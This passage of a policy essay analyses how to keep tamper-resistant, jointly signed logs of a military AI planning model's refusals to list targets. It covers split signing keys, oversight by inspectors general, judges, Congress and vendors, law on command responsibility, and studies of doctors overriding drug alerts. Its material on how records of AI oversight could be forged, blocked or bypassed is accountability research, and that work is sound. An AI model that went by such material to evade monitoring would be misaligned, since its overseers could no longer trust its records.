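That procedure protects against outsiders when the two units trust each other. The NSA belongs to the same department as the units, so it would offer less protection if the department wanted to change a record. Simmons warns in the same paper that a legitimate receiver who uses inside information to forge messages is particularly hard to deal with, and that senders may disown messages they sent. Anyone investigating a refused order would have to consider both possibilities.

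### Inspectors general and military judges

An inspector general's office is well suited to reading sealed entries because it audits a department from within. Its staff have clearances, know the organisation and can compel officials to produce documents. If the office held only the reading key, it could not forge a refusal, though it could hide one by declining to open the entry. If it also held the log's signing key, it could leave entries out.

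The inspector general's main weakness is its superiors' power over it. American law lets the Secretary of Defense stop an inspector general's inquiry into sensitive operational plans on national security grounds, provided that Congress receives an explanation. An inquiry into a planning model's refusal to list a building would fall within that power. The president can also dismiss the inspector general, as President Trump did in January 2025, along with more than a dozen others.

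A military judge would be better placed to decide who may read a particular entry. American military judges can already issue warrants for stored electronic communications, and the law forbids commanders from writing performance reports on the judges who hear their cases. An investigator would have to name the building and the night and give a reason, which would protect the army from a general search of its target files.

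Judges would be a poor choice for approving new models. They are used to deciding disputes after hearing both sides, but a security fix may need approval within hours. They are also officers with careers in the service whose conduct they are judging.

### The legislature

A legislature is outside the military chain of command and controls the military's budget. Congressional committees already receive secret briefings, and the Pentagon must notify them within 48 hours of certain lethal operations outside declared war zones. A committee with the key to read the log would not have had to ask the Pentagon whether AI picked out the school in Minab, provided that the log existed and covered the relevant system.

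A committee with read-only access could not forge an entry. But the majority might vote not to open the record of a refusal that embarrassed its own party's government, or might leak one that embarrassed an opponent. Requiring a signature from each party would stop either from opening an entry alone, but would also let either keep it closed. Opening entries automatically to the committee's senior members after a fixed time would remove that veto but reduce secrecy.

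The case against giving a legislative committee power over replacements is stronger. Legislators change after elections, rarely have technical staff to test a model, and may be away when a wartime update arrives. The committee could sensibly set the rules for approval in advance and leave individual decisions to someone else.

### An ally or an international body

An ally comes closest to the monitor in Simmons's design, because it has its own laboratories, secrets and chain of command. If the ally signed the log, the army could not secretly produce a second version. If it also vouched for the hardware, it could invent refusals to embarrass the army and withhold receipts to disrupt operations it disliked. It could also disrupt operations by accident, for example if its own network failed.

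An ally could also read the log for its own purposes unless it saw only hashes. Even then, the army would have to guard against hidden messages in any signing device the ally supplied. If the ally's aircraft took part in the strike, the ally would share the motive to hide the refusal.

An international secretariat has less reason to favour one army, and the test-ban network shows that states will let such a body certify keys for equipment on their own territory. But that equipment detects earthquakes and explosions, which other countries' instruments can detect anyway. Few governments would let a body with staff from rival states read their target files. A secretariat could instead countersign hashes without reading the underlying records, as an independent witness does. It would then have little to leak, and it would not handle any replies that it could forge.

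### The vendor and OpenAI's agreement

The vendor is the obvious body to sign models, since it knows what it delivered. But it could also sign an altered model, for example if the customer asked for fewer refusals. A vendor that held the log could invent a refusal after a disaster or hide that its model had recommended the target. If it ran the model on its own servers, it could cut off the customer's access.

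OpenAI claimed a good deal of control in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), which announced its deal to supply models for the Pentagon's classified systems. It published the announcement on 28 February, the day after the two sides reached the deal and the day of the Minab strike. The company said it would keep "full discretion" over its safety stack (the filters and other safeguards around the model) and would run and update the classifiers itself. The models would run only in the cloud, not on drones or other equipment in the field. OpenAI engineers with security clearances would work with the government, and cleared safety researchers would be "in the loop".

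OpenAI said this arrangement would let it independently verify that nobody crossed its three red lines, which prohibit mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions. It also said it could end the contract if the government broke the terms. OpenAI promised not to supply "guardrails off" models. That promise is hard to reconcile with the disputed contract clause calling for models with minimal refusal rates, unless OpenAI is right that the clause never took effect.

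The planner's request would probably not cross any of these lines. A human adds the building to the list, so the model neither directs a weapon nor makes the decision alone. The published contract language allows use for "all lawful purposes" and forbids using the model to independently direct autonomous weapons where law or policy requires human control. OpenAI's classifiers could work perfectly without flagging that the planner had ignored the model.

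OpenAI also didn't explain whether its staff could read individual requests, whether anyone would keep a record of refusals, or what would happen if the Pentagon told it to switch a classifier off. Secrecy law would bar cleared employees who saw the 2:10 refusal from publishing it, but they could report it to an inspector general or to Congress through official channels.

The Pentagon objected to this sort of control when it was negotiating with Anthropic. Officials told Axios that arguing with a company over individual uses, before or after the fact, would be unworkable (*Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma*). If a model stops working because the company disapproves of an operation, the commander could lose troops, and voters cannot remove the company's directors.

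The same article shows how hard it is to learn what a vendor can see. One source doubted Anthropic's claim to have enough visibility into the Pentagon's use of Claude, while another said that the company had visibility and was confident the military was following its policies. The California court case supports the first source, with evidence that Anthropic could not see or change anything once Claude was running on the Pentagon's systems.

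On paper, then, OpenAI kept control that Anthropic lacked. But this compares a company's public description of its own contract with sworn evidence about how a system worked. Contract terms can also change quickly, either adding or removing protections. By 2 March, three days after the deal, OpenAI and the Pentagon had agreed on stronger wording about surveillance, although Axios' *Scoop* reported that they had not yet formally signed it.

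A vendor with the power to block a model's replacement would also be in a weak position to use it, because after what happened to Anthropic, a vendor that insisted on keeping a refusing model in service might expect to lose the customer. Vendors are better suited to signing what they deliver and keeping old versions, since they can do both without defying the army during a war.

### How to split a key

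Each candidate has a motive to abuse some power, so an army could divide a power among several holders. In a "3 of 5" arrangement, any three of the five holders can sign together. Getting a false signature therefore requires winning over three holders. Blocking a genuine one also requires three, because the remaining two cannot sign.

In general, if k of n holders must sign, forging takes k of them and blocking takes n − k + 1.

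| Signatures required | Holders needed to forge | Holders needed to block |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 1 | 5 |
| 3 of 5 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 of 5 | 4 | 2 |
| 5 of 5 | 5 | 1 |

Requiring signatures from 4 of 5 key holders instead of 3 makes forgery harder but obstruction easier. Simmons's chain goes furthest, because every party must sign. That suited a seismic station, where a loss of data was itself a warning and the host could stop the data anyway by cutting the cable. It would suit a planning system badly, because any one key holder could stop the log.

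Mathematicians can split a key by treating it as a point on a curve. Suppose the key is 7 and the curve is y = 7 + 2x + x², which equals 7 when x is 0. The five holders receive its values at x = 1 to 5, which are 10, 15, 22, 31 and 42. Any three of these points determine the curve and therefore the key, but two are not enough, because for every possible key there is a curve of this kind that passes through both. Real systems use very large numbers and work with remainders, so that two holders learn nothing about the key.

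Reassembling a split key to sign a message would briefly put the whole key on one computer, where somebody could copy it. With threshold signatures, each holder uses their own piece to produce part of the signature, so nobody has to reassemble the key. The holders should also generate the pieces jointly, because a person who made the key and handed out the pieces could keep a copy.

For a refusal log, five ordinary keys and a rule requiring a minimum number of signatures may be even better than a threshold signature, which usually doesn't show which holders took part. Separate signatures identify the signers, so an investigator could see that the vendor, the inspector general and the command had approved October's model, and ask each of them why.

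The number of key holders who must sign should depend on what their signatures authorize. Suppose each of five holders can be reached 95 per cent of the time, independently of the others. Too few would be reachable about 0.1 per cent of the time under a 3 of 5 rule, and about 2.3 per cent under a 4 of 5 rule. The log needs signatures day and night, so 3 of 5 fits it better. Replacing a model is rarer and can usually wait, so an army could require 4 of 5. Any two holders could then keep a refusing model in place by not signing.

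Commanders would object that two outsiders could then block updates to the army's software in wartime. The rules could let the command switch off a faulty model immediately, without anyone's permission, but require four signatures to install its replacement. Staff would have to work by hand in the meantime, which is a real drawback, but the army would still find it hard to replace a model that refuses with one that complies before anyone outside had looked at the reason.

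### When the holders share a superior

Split keys protect against abuse only to the extent that the holders decide independently. Suppose each of five holders has a one-in-ten chance of agreeing to sign a false entry. If they decide separately, the chance of a forgery is about 0.9 per cent when three signatures are required and about 0.05 per cent when four are required. If all five obey one commander who has a one-in-ten chance of ordering the forgery, the chance is 10 per cent under either rule, the same as with a single key.

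The commander could block a record as easily as forge one, because a single instruction to all five key holders would stop the log from accepting a refusal or keep an inquiry from reading it. Placing the holders in different buildings and giving them different job titles would make the system look more independent than it was.

An army should therefore count the separate chains of command among its key holders rather than the number of keys. Suppose the five holders are the operating command, the inspector general, the vendor, a legislative committee and an ally. The Secretary of Defense is above the command and can limit the inspector general, so the Secretary may control two votes in a dispute over a secret strike. If three of the five votes are required, the Secretary would need only one more to forge or to block, and it might come from the vendor, which depends on the Secretary's department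 for contracts. If four are required, the Secretary would need two more to forge but could already block.

Replacing the inspector general with a civilian judge would leave the Secretary with one dependable vote and perhaps the vendor's. With a 3-of-5 threshold, those two could not forge or block the log unless another holder joined them. With a 4-of-5 threshold, they could block both the log and an order replacing the model. Blocking the replacement would matter less, because the refusing model would stay in place.

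Having five officers hold keys gives more protection than having one, even if all five serve under the same commander. Under a 3-of-5 rule, a commander who wants a false entry has to ask at least three people, and each of them can refuse, keep a copy of the instruction or testify years later.

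## Whether a recorded refusal restrains the person who overrides it

The main argument for recording a model's refusal is that, although the model has no career to lose, the record can show that somebody was warned. If the software shows a commander the model's reasons (the painted yard, the separate entrance and the nine-year-old file) at 2:10 and the commander signs an override at 3:10, the commander cannot later claim that nobody had raised them. Supporters hope that an officer who knows this will look again before signing. That is more likely if a warning changes the officer's legal position and somebody can see the record afterwards.

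### Notice and command responsibility

Article 28 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that founded the International Criminal Court, covers crimes by forces under a commander's effective control. It makes the commander responsible if he or she knew of the crimes or "owing to the circumstances at the time, should have known", and failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent or punish them. A refusal in the log could help prove that the commander knew. If the log also showed that nobody checked the building in the next hour, it could help prove that the commander failed to act.

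But the refusal must have reached the commander. In 1948, an American tribunal at Nuremberg trying Wilhelm List and other German generals held that a commander cannot ordinarily deny knowledge of reports received at his headquarters. A message on a junior planner's screen is further from the commander than a report to headquarters. The software should therefore send each refusal to the officer who will approve the target. That officer's signature on the override would then prove receipt.

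Article 28 also requires an underlying crime. If the planner honestly believed the building was a barracks, the strike may not be a war crime, because the crime of attacking civilian buildings requires intent. The commander would then not be liable under Article 28. The refusal makes it harder for the planner to claim an honest mistake, but they could still say they had read the model's reasons and thought them wrong.

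The warning matters more under the rules on precautions. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military, and to cancel the attack if it turns out not to be. If a school's status is in doubt, they must presume that it is civilian. The United States has not ratified the protocol but accepts a duty to take feasible precautions. *Designing Lawful Military AI* (Assaad and Dorsey, 2025) stresses that commanders keep this duty whatever technology they use. An investigator would want to know what the staff did between 2:10 and 3:10, such as whether they ordered a new image or called an analyst.

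An American court-martial can also convict an officer of dereliction of duty or negligent homicide without proof that the officer intended to attack civilians. An ignored warning is useful evidence of negligence.

The refusal would still be evidence only that the person who overrode it had been warned, not that the strike was illegal. The model might have been wrong because soldiers had moved into the building that afternoon. An unlawful strike would also remain unlawful if no model had objected to it.

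### The duty to disobey

A pilot or junior planner who receives the order has a separate duty to disobey it if it is unlawful. Under the American Manual for Courts-Martial, obeying orders is no defence if the accused knew that the order was unlawful, or if a person of ordinary sense and understanding would have known. Australian law is similar. Walker-Munro, in *Autonomous systems, superior orders and manifest unlawfulness*, argues that this duty requires soldiers to be aware that an order could be unlawful and willing to ask about it. He also wants procedures that let them question an AI system's output.

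A model's refusal does not make an order manifestly unlawful. A problem that takes software to find, by comparing the dates of a file and an image, is hardly obvious to an ordinary person. But once the crew has read that the building has a painted yard and a separate entrance, it has a specific reason to ask for confirmation, which is much more to act on than a bare "request declined".

Even a clear warning may have little effect. In October 2015 a US gunship attacked a hospital run by Médecins Sans Frontières in Kunduz, Afghanistan, killing 42 people. General John Campbell told reporters that the crew had radioed the hospital's coordinates to its headquarters a minute before firing. Those coordinates were on the headquarters' no-strike list, but staff there did not notice the match. The military disciplined 16 people through measures such as reprimands and removal from command, but charged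 nobody with a crime. General Joseph Votel said the term "war crime" is typically reserved for intentional acts. A signed override would be stronger evidence than an unnoticed match because it would show that an officer had seen the objection, though it would not prove that the officer believed it.

### A signed log in a court-martial

A prosecutor would have to authenticate the 2:10 refusal before using it at a court-martial. Military Rule of Evidence 901 requires enough evidence to support a finding that the item is what the prosecutor claims. This threshold is low, and the members of the court-martial (its jury) still decide how much weight to give the record. One permitted method is to describe the process that produced the record and show that it gives accurate results. An engineer could explain the signature, the log's receipt and the hardware report.

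The engineer might not have to appear in person. Since 2017, federal rules have allowed a qualified person to certify an electronic record in writing, and to certify a copy by comparing its hash with the original's. Changes to these rules normally apply to courts-martial after 18 months. The prosecutor would have to give the defence notice and a chance to challenge the certificate. The defence might argue that somebody had stolen the signing key or set the server's clock wrong, or that the record, though authentic, might be incomplete.

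The hearsay rule would probably not keep the refusal out of evidence. The highest American military court held in *United States v. Blazier* (2010) that machine-generated data are not statements by a person and so are not hearsay. The prosecutor could also argue, more simply, that the refusal is offered to show what the commander read, whether or not it was correct.

If the prosecutor wanted to use the same refusal to prove that the building was a school, the members would need a reason to trust the model's judgement. In August 2025 the federal judiciary published a draft Rule 707, which would hold some machine output offered without an expert to the same reliability test as an expert's opinion. The version of the model that was running and its record on comparable images would then matter. The prosecutor would be safer using the images themselves to prove what the building was.

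### What classification would keep back

The accused officer might want the log too, for example to show that the same model had recommended the building as a target a week earlier. Military Rule of Evidence 505 lets the government withhold classified information whose disclosure would harm national security. The judge can approve a redacted copy, a summary or an agreed statement of facts instead. If none of these allows a fair trial, the judge can dismiss the charge, so an army that classified the model's reasons for refusing could protect the officer who overrode the refusal.

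Survivors and relatives would have even less access. American courts have been reluctant to hear lawsuits over military strikes, so a family may never reach the stage where it can demand documents. In 2010 the federal appeals court in Washington rejected a lawsuit by the owners of a Sudanese medicine factory, which American missiles had destroyed in 1998. The owners said the United States had mistaken the factory for a chemical weapons site, but the court held that whether the strike was justified was a political question.

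Legislators cannot freely publish what they learn in classified briefings, and those briefings may cover general trends without mentioning a particular refused order. If outsiders already hold a dated hash of the log entry, a later government could declassify the entry and let them confirm that nobody had altered it since that date. Declassification might take decades, which would weaken the record's effect on the officer deciding whether to sign the override.

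### What current and proposed rules require

The main American policy is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), or Directive 3000.09. It requires technology and data sources that relevant personnel can audit, but it covers only weapons, which probably excludes the planning model. It never mentions refusals. The closest provision requires a weapon that cannot complete an attack within the commander's limits to stop or ask the operator for more input, but the directive does not specifically require logging that event.

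In June 2026 President Trump ordered an update within 90 days. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) says the update should ensure the adoption of AI systems that "respect the chain of command". The deadline fell on 3 September, and it is unclear from public sources whether the Pentagon met it. The memorandum does not mention refusals or logs, but it defines "controllability" as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and to correct it. A refusal log could serve that purpose.

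According to *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026), the defence act for fiscal year 2026 requires the Pentagon to notify Congress within 30 days, with its reasons, when it waives the review of a weapon under Directive 3000.09. Ignoring a model's objection to a target produces no such explanation. The same act requires a framework for assessing AI models by June 2027, but its definition of a major system covers only those with at least 500 users a year, which might exclude a specialised planning tool.

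Several bills would go further. One of them, Senator Mark Kelly's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026*, introduced in June, covers any AI capability the Pentagon operates. It would require records of target data, decision logic and operators' actions, in enough detail for a review after an attack. It would also centralize incident reports, including those of cases in which an AI system selected a target against the commander's intent. The bill has no category for an AI system that declined a target. Staff might report a refusal as "unintended or anomalous weapon system behavior", which would class it with malfunctions.

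Senator Adam Schiff's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* would require similar records, along with the name of a commander accountable for each engagement or class of engagements. Its record-keeping clause does not mention refusals either, and it applies to weapon systems, so the Pentagon could argue that it doesn't cover separate planning software.

The annual defence bill is more likely to pass than either of these. The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft would require records of target selection data and logic, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The House committee's version would extend Directive 3000.09 to AI that supports planning or recommends targets, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. Together the two versions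 would cover the planner's software and create a record of its reasoning, although neither article describes a requirement to record refusals. Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On ‘Right To Repair’ Reform* reported that negotiators were still working on the final bill in late November.

The European Union's AI Act excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. It requires the high-risk systems it does cover to record events automatically, and organisations using them must generally keep the logs for at least six months. Six months would be too short for an investigator who arrives after a year. The act's logging article does not mention refusals.

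UN General Assembly resolution 79/239 of December 2024 affirmed that the laws of war apply at every stage of a military AI system's life. Governments have also been negotiating a text on autonomous weapons in Geneva, with a deadline of November 2026, when a review conference meets. The May 2025 draft called for human judgement and control suited to the context but did not require a record of a machine's refusals. The lawyer Khachatryan comes closer to such a requirement in *Military AI Challenges Human Accountability*. He argues that the existing duty of precaution creates a need for tamper-resistant records of "every input and decision", and he wants proportionality records to include the options that commanders rejected.

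Soldiers could start recording refusals before any law changes. The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development website, published draft procedures for units that receive AI recommendations. Under one of them, the unit reviews each AI-derived strike afterward and records the model, its stated confidence and the checks people made. This review covers strikes that the AI recommended, so a unit would have to add those the AI declined.

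### How doctors respond to recorded warnings

Hospitals have decades of experience with software that warns professionals about their decisions. When a doctor orders a drug, the prescribing system checks it against the patient's allergies, other drugs and kidney function, and shows a warning if it finds a conflict. The doctor can cancel the order or override the warning, often by choosing a reason from a menu, and the system records the choice.

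Doctors override most computerized drug safety warnings. *Overriding of drug safety alerts in computerized physician order entry* (van der Sijs et al., 2006) found override rates between 49 and 96 per cent across earlier studies. In *Physicians' decisions to override computerized drug alerts in primary care* (Weingart et al., 2003), doctors at five American primary care practices overrode 91.2 per cent of allergy warnings and 89.4 per cent of warnings about serious drug interactions. But reviewers judged 36.5 per cent of the warnings they examined to be inappropriate, so many of the overrides were medically sound.

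*Overrides of medication-related clinical decision support alerts in outpatients* (Nanji et al., 2014) found that doctors overrode 52.6 per cent of about 157,000 warnings, and that reviewers considered 53 per cent of a sample of those overrides appropriate. Reviewers approved of 92 per cent of the overrides of allergy warnings, but only 12 per cent for warnings about kidney function. Many allergy entries are old or describe a mild side effect, while a kidney warning usually reflects a recent test result. An overall override rate can therefore hide a small group of warnings that doctors should have followed.

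In *Prospective evaluation of medication-related clinical decision support over-rides in the intensive care unit*, Wong and colleagues (2018) judged 81.6 per cent of overrides appropriate. They found 16.5 actual or potential drug injuries per 100 inappropriate overrides, compared with 2.7 per 100 appropriate ones.

Making clinicians respond to a warning does not necessarily change what they prescribe. Strom and colleagues (2010) ran a randomised trial of a warning against combining the blood thinner warfarin with certain painkillers. One group had to enter a response before continuing, while the other saw an ordinary warning. The first group avoided the combination after 25 per cent of warnings and the second after 28 per cent, a difference small enough to be chance.

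The same researchers also tested a warning that nearly blocked orders for warfarin with an antibiotic. Clinicians dropped the order after 57.2 per cent of these warnings, compared with 13.5 per cent in the control group. The trial ended early because four patients had their treatment delayed. A commander could fairly cite these delays against a system that makes refusals hard to override.

A written reason had more effect when colleagues could see it. *Effect of Behavioral Interventions on Inappropriate Antibiotic Prescribing Among Primary Care Practices* (Meeker and colleagues, 2016) studied infections that antibiotics do not help. In one group, a doctor who prescribed an antibiotic anyway had to type a justification, which appeared in the patient's record. If the doctor left it blank, the record stated that no justification had been given. Over 18 months, inappropriate prescribing fell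 from 23.2 to 5.2 per cent in this group and from 24.1 to 13.1 per cent in the control group, so the requirement accounts for a drop of about seven percentage points.

The improvement faded after the prompts stopped. Linder and colleagues (2017) found that a year later the rate in the justification group had risen from 6.1 to 10.2 per cent, close to the control group's 11.8 per cent. For a refusal log, this suggests that giving a reason another officer will read is more effective than choosing one from a menu, and that the requirement to give it has to be permanent.

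The comparison with hospitals is loose. Patients can usually obtain their medical records and may sue, whereas people near a target can do neither, so the pressure on a commander is probably weaker. A pharmacist also reviews many of a doctor's orders, while a military planner working at night may have no such reviewer. But a commander may see far fewer refusals than a doctor sees drug warnings, and could study each one for longer. Nobody has published a trial of recorded refusals with military staff, so the size of any effect on them is unknown.

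### When most refusals are mistaken

The override rates suggest that officers would soon treat refusals as routine. This is plausible because most refusals could be of lawful targets. Suppose planners submit 1,000 targets, ten of them unlawful. The model refuses nine of the unlawful ones, but also 5 per cent of the lawful ones, or about 50.

| Lawful targets refused | Total refusals | Correct refusals | Share correct |
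|---|---|---|---|
| 5 per cent | about 59 | 9 | 15 per cent |
| 0.5 per cent | about 14 | 9 | 64 per cent |

In the first row, an officer who overrides every refusal without reading it is right 85 per cent of the time and learns to keep doing so. A defence lawyer could also argue that a warning from this model gave the commander very little information. In the second row, the officer has good reason to stop and read. False refusals must therefore be reduced if the record is to restrain anybody, and the Pentagon's wish for fewer of them is partly compatible with that aim.

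Staff could also separate refusals by reason. If past reviews showed that refusals over old files were usually right and those triggered by words such as "engage" were usually wrong, only overrides of the first kind would need a senior officer's signature. Hospitals could have learned to do the same from the difference between kidney and allergy warnings.

### Buying a model that never refuses

A commander who expects every refusal to become evidence has a reason to prefer a model that does not refuse, and a vendor has a reason to supply one. Existing policy strengthens the vendor's reason. The White House memorandum directs agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, one of which is that no company may be able to prevent the use of a system the military depends on. Whether a trained refusal counts as preventing use is debatable, but a cautious vendor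 would not want to risk losing a contract over it.

A recent order on counter-drone weapons requires officials who reject a commander's request to sign an explanation and send it to a central task force, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the Pentagon issued a corrected copy in November. The order concerns human officials, and it makes sense when slow approvals leave troops exposed. A refusal log would instead require the person who overrides a refusal to explain why.

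The best reply to this objection is to make the duty independent of the model. If every strike required a signed reason for believing the target was military, a commander would gain less by choosing a model that never objects. A contract could also include the minimum refusal rate for unlawful orders described earlier. Both measures need a buyer or a legislature that wants them, and the bills before Congress contain neither. Without them, the log could well make the problem worse, because the army would have fewer warnings and fewer records of them.

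### Relying on the model's silence

A commander might also defend a bad strike by pointing out that the model had not objected. This is a weak legal defence, because the Pentagon holds that responsibility for lawful use rests with the operator and the chain of command, "not within the software itself" (quoted in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*).

The commander's claim that the model did not refuse could still persuade a superior or a jury, and sometimes it should carry a little weight. If the model in the example refuses nine of the ten unlawful targets, only one of the roughly 941 targets it accepts is unlawful. If it refuses just one of the ten, nine of about 949 are unlawful, which is hardly better than the original ten in 1,000. An investigator should therefore check the claim against the model's test results. If the model almost never refuses, the lack of a refusal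 is almost no evidence that a target is lawful, and an officer who knew that had no good reason to rely on it.

### Who has to read the log

A log of refusals does little to deter an officer if nobody reads it. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, published a survey of officials from ten Pentagon AI projects. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that officials from three of the projects did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their systems after deployment. The office that helps teach the Pentagon's guidelines for responsible AI had filled only three of its ten authorised posts, and the department was unlikely to fill the others.

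Kelly's bill would require analysts to look for trends in the incident reports and brief Congress on them twice a year. It would model the reporting on aviation safety systems. In the US system for pilots, NASA removes the reporter's identity, and regulators generally waive penalties for unintentional violations that a pilot reports promptly. These protections encourage people to admit mistakes, but they would defeat the purpose of a record meant to hold a named officer to account. An army could keep two systems, one for voluntary error reports and another for signed overrides.

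The second system needs someone who can read the refusal and act on it before the strike. When the officer signs at 3:10, the software could send the refusal and the reason for the override to a military lawyer, who would have a few minutes to ask for a new image. In an emergency, the strike could go ahead and the lawyer would read the entry the next morning. An inspector could also review every override that preceded a report of civilian deaths, plus a random sample of the rest. If that sample covered one override in ten, an officer who overrode refusals 20 times without good reason would have an 88 per cent chance of having at least one reviewed.
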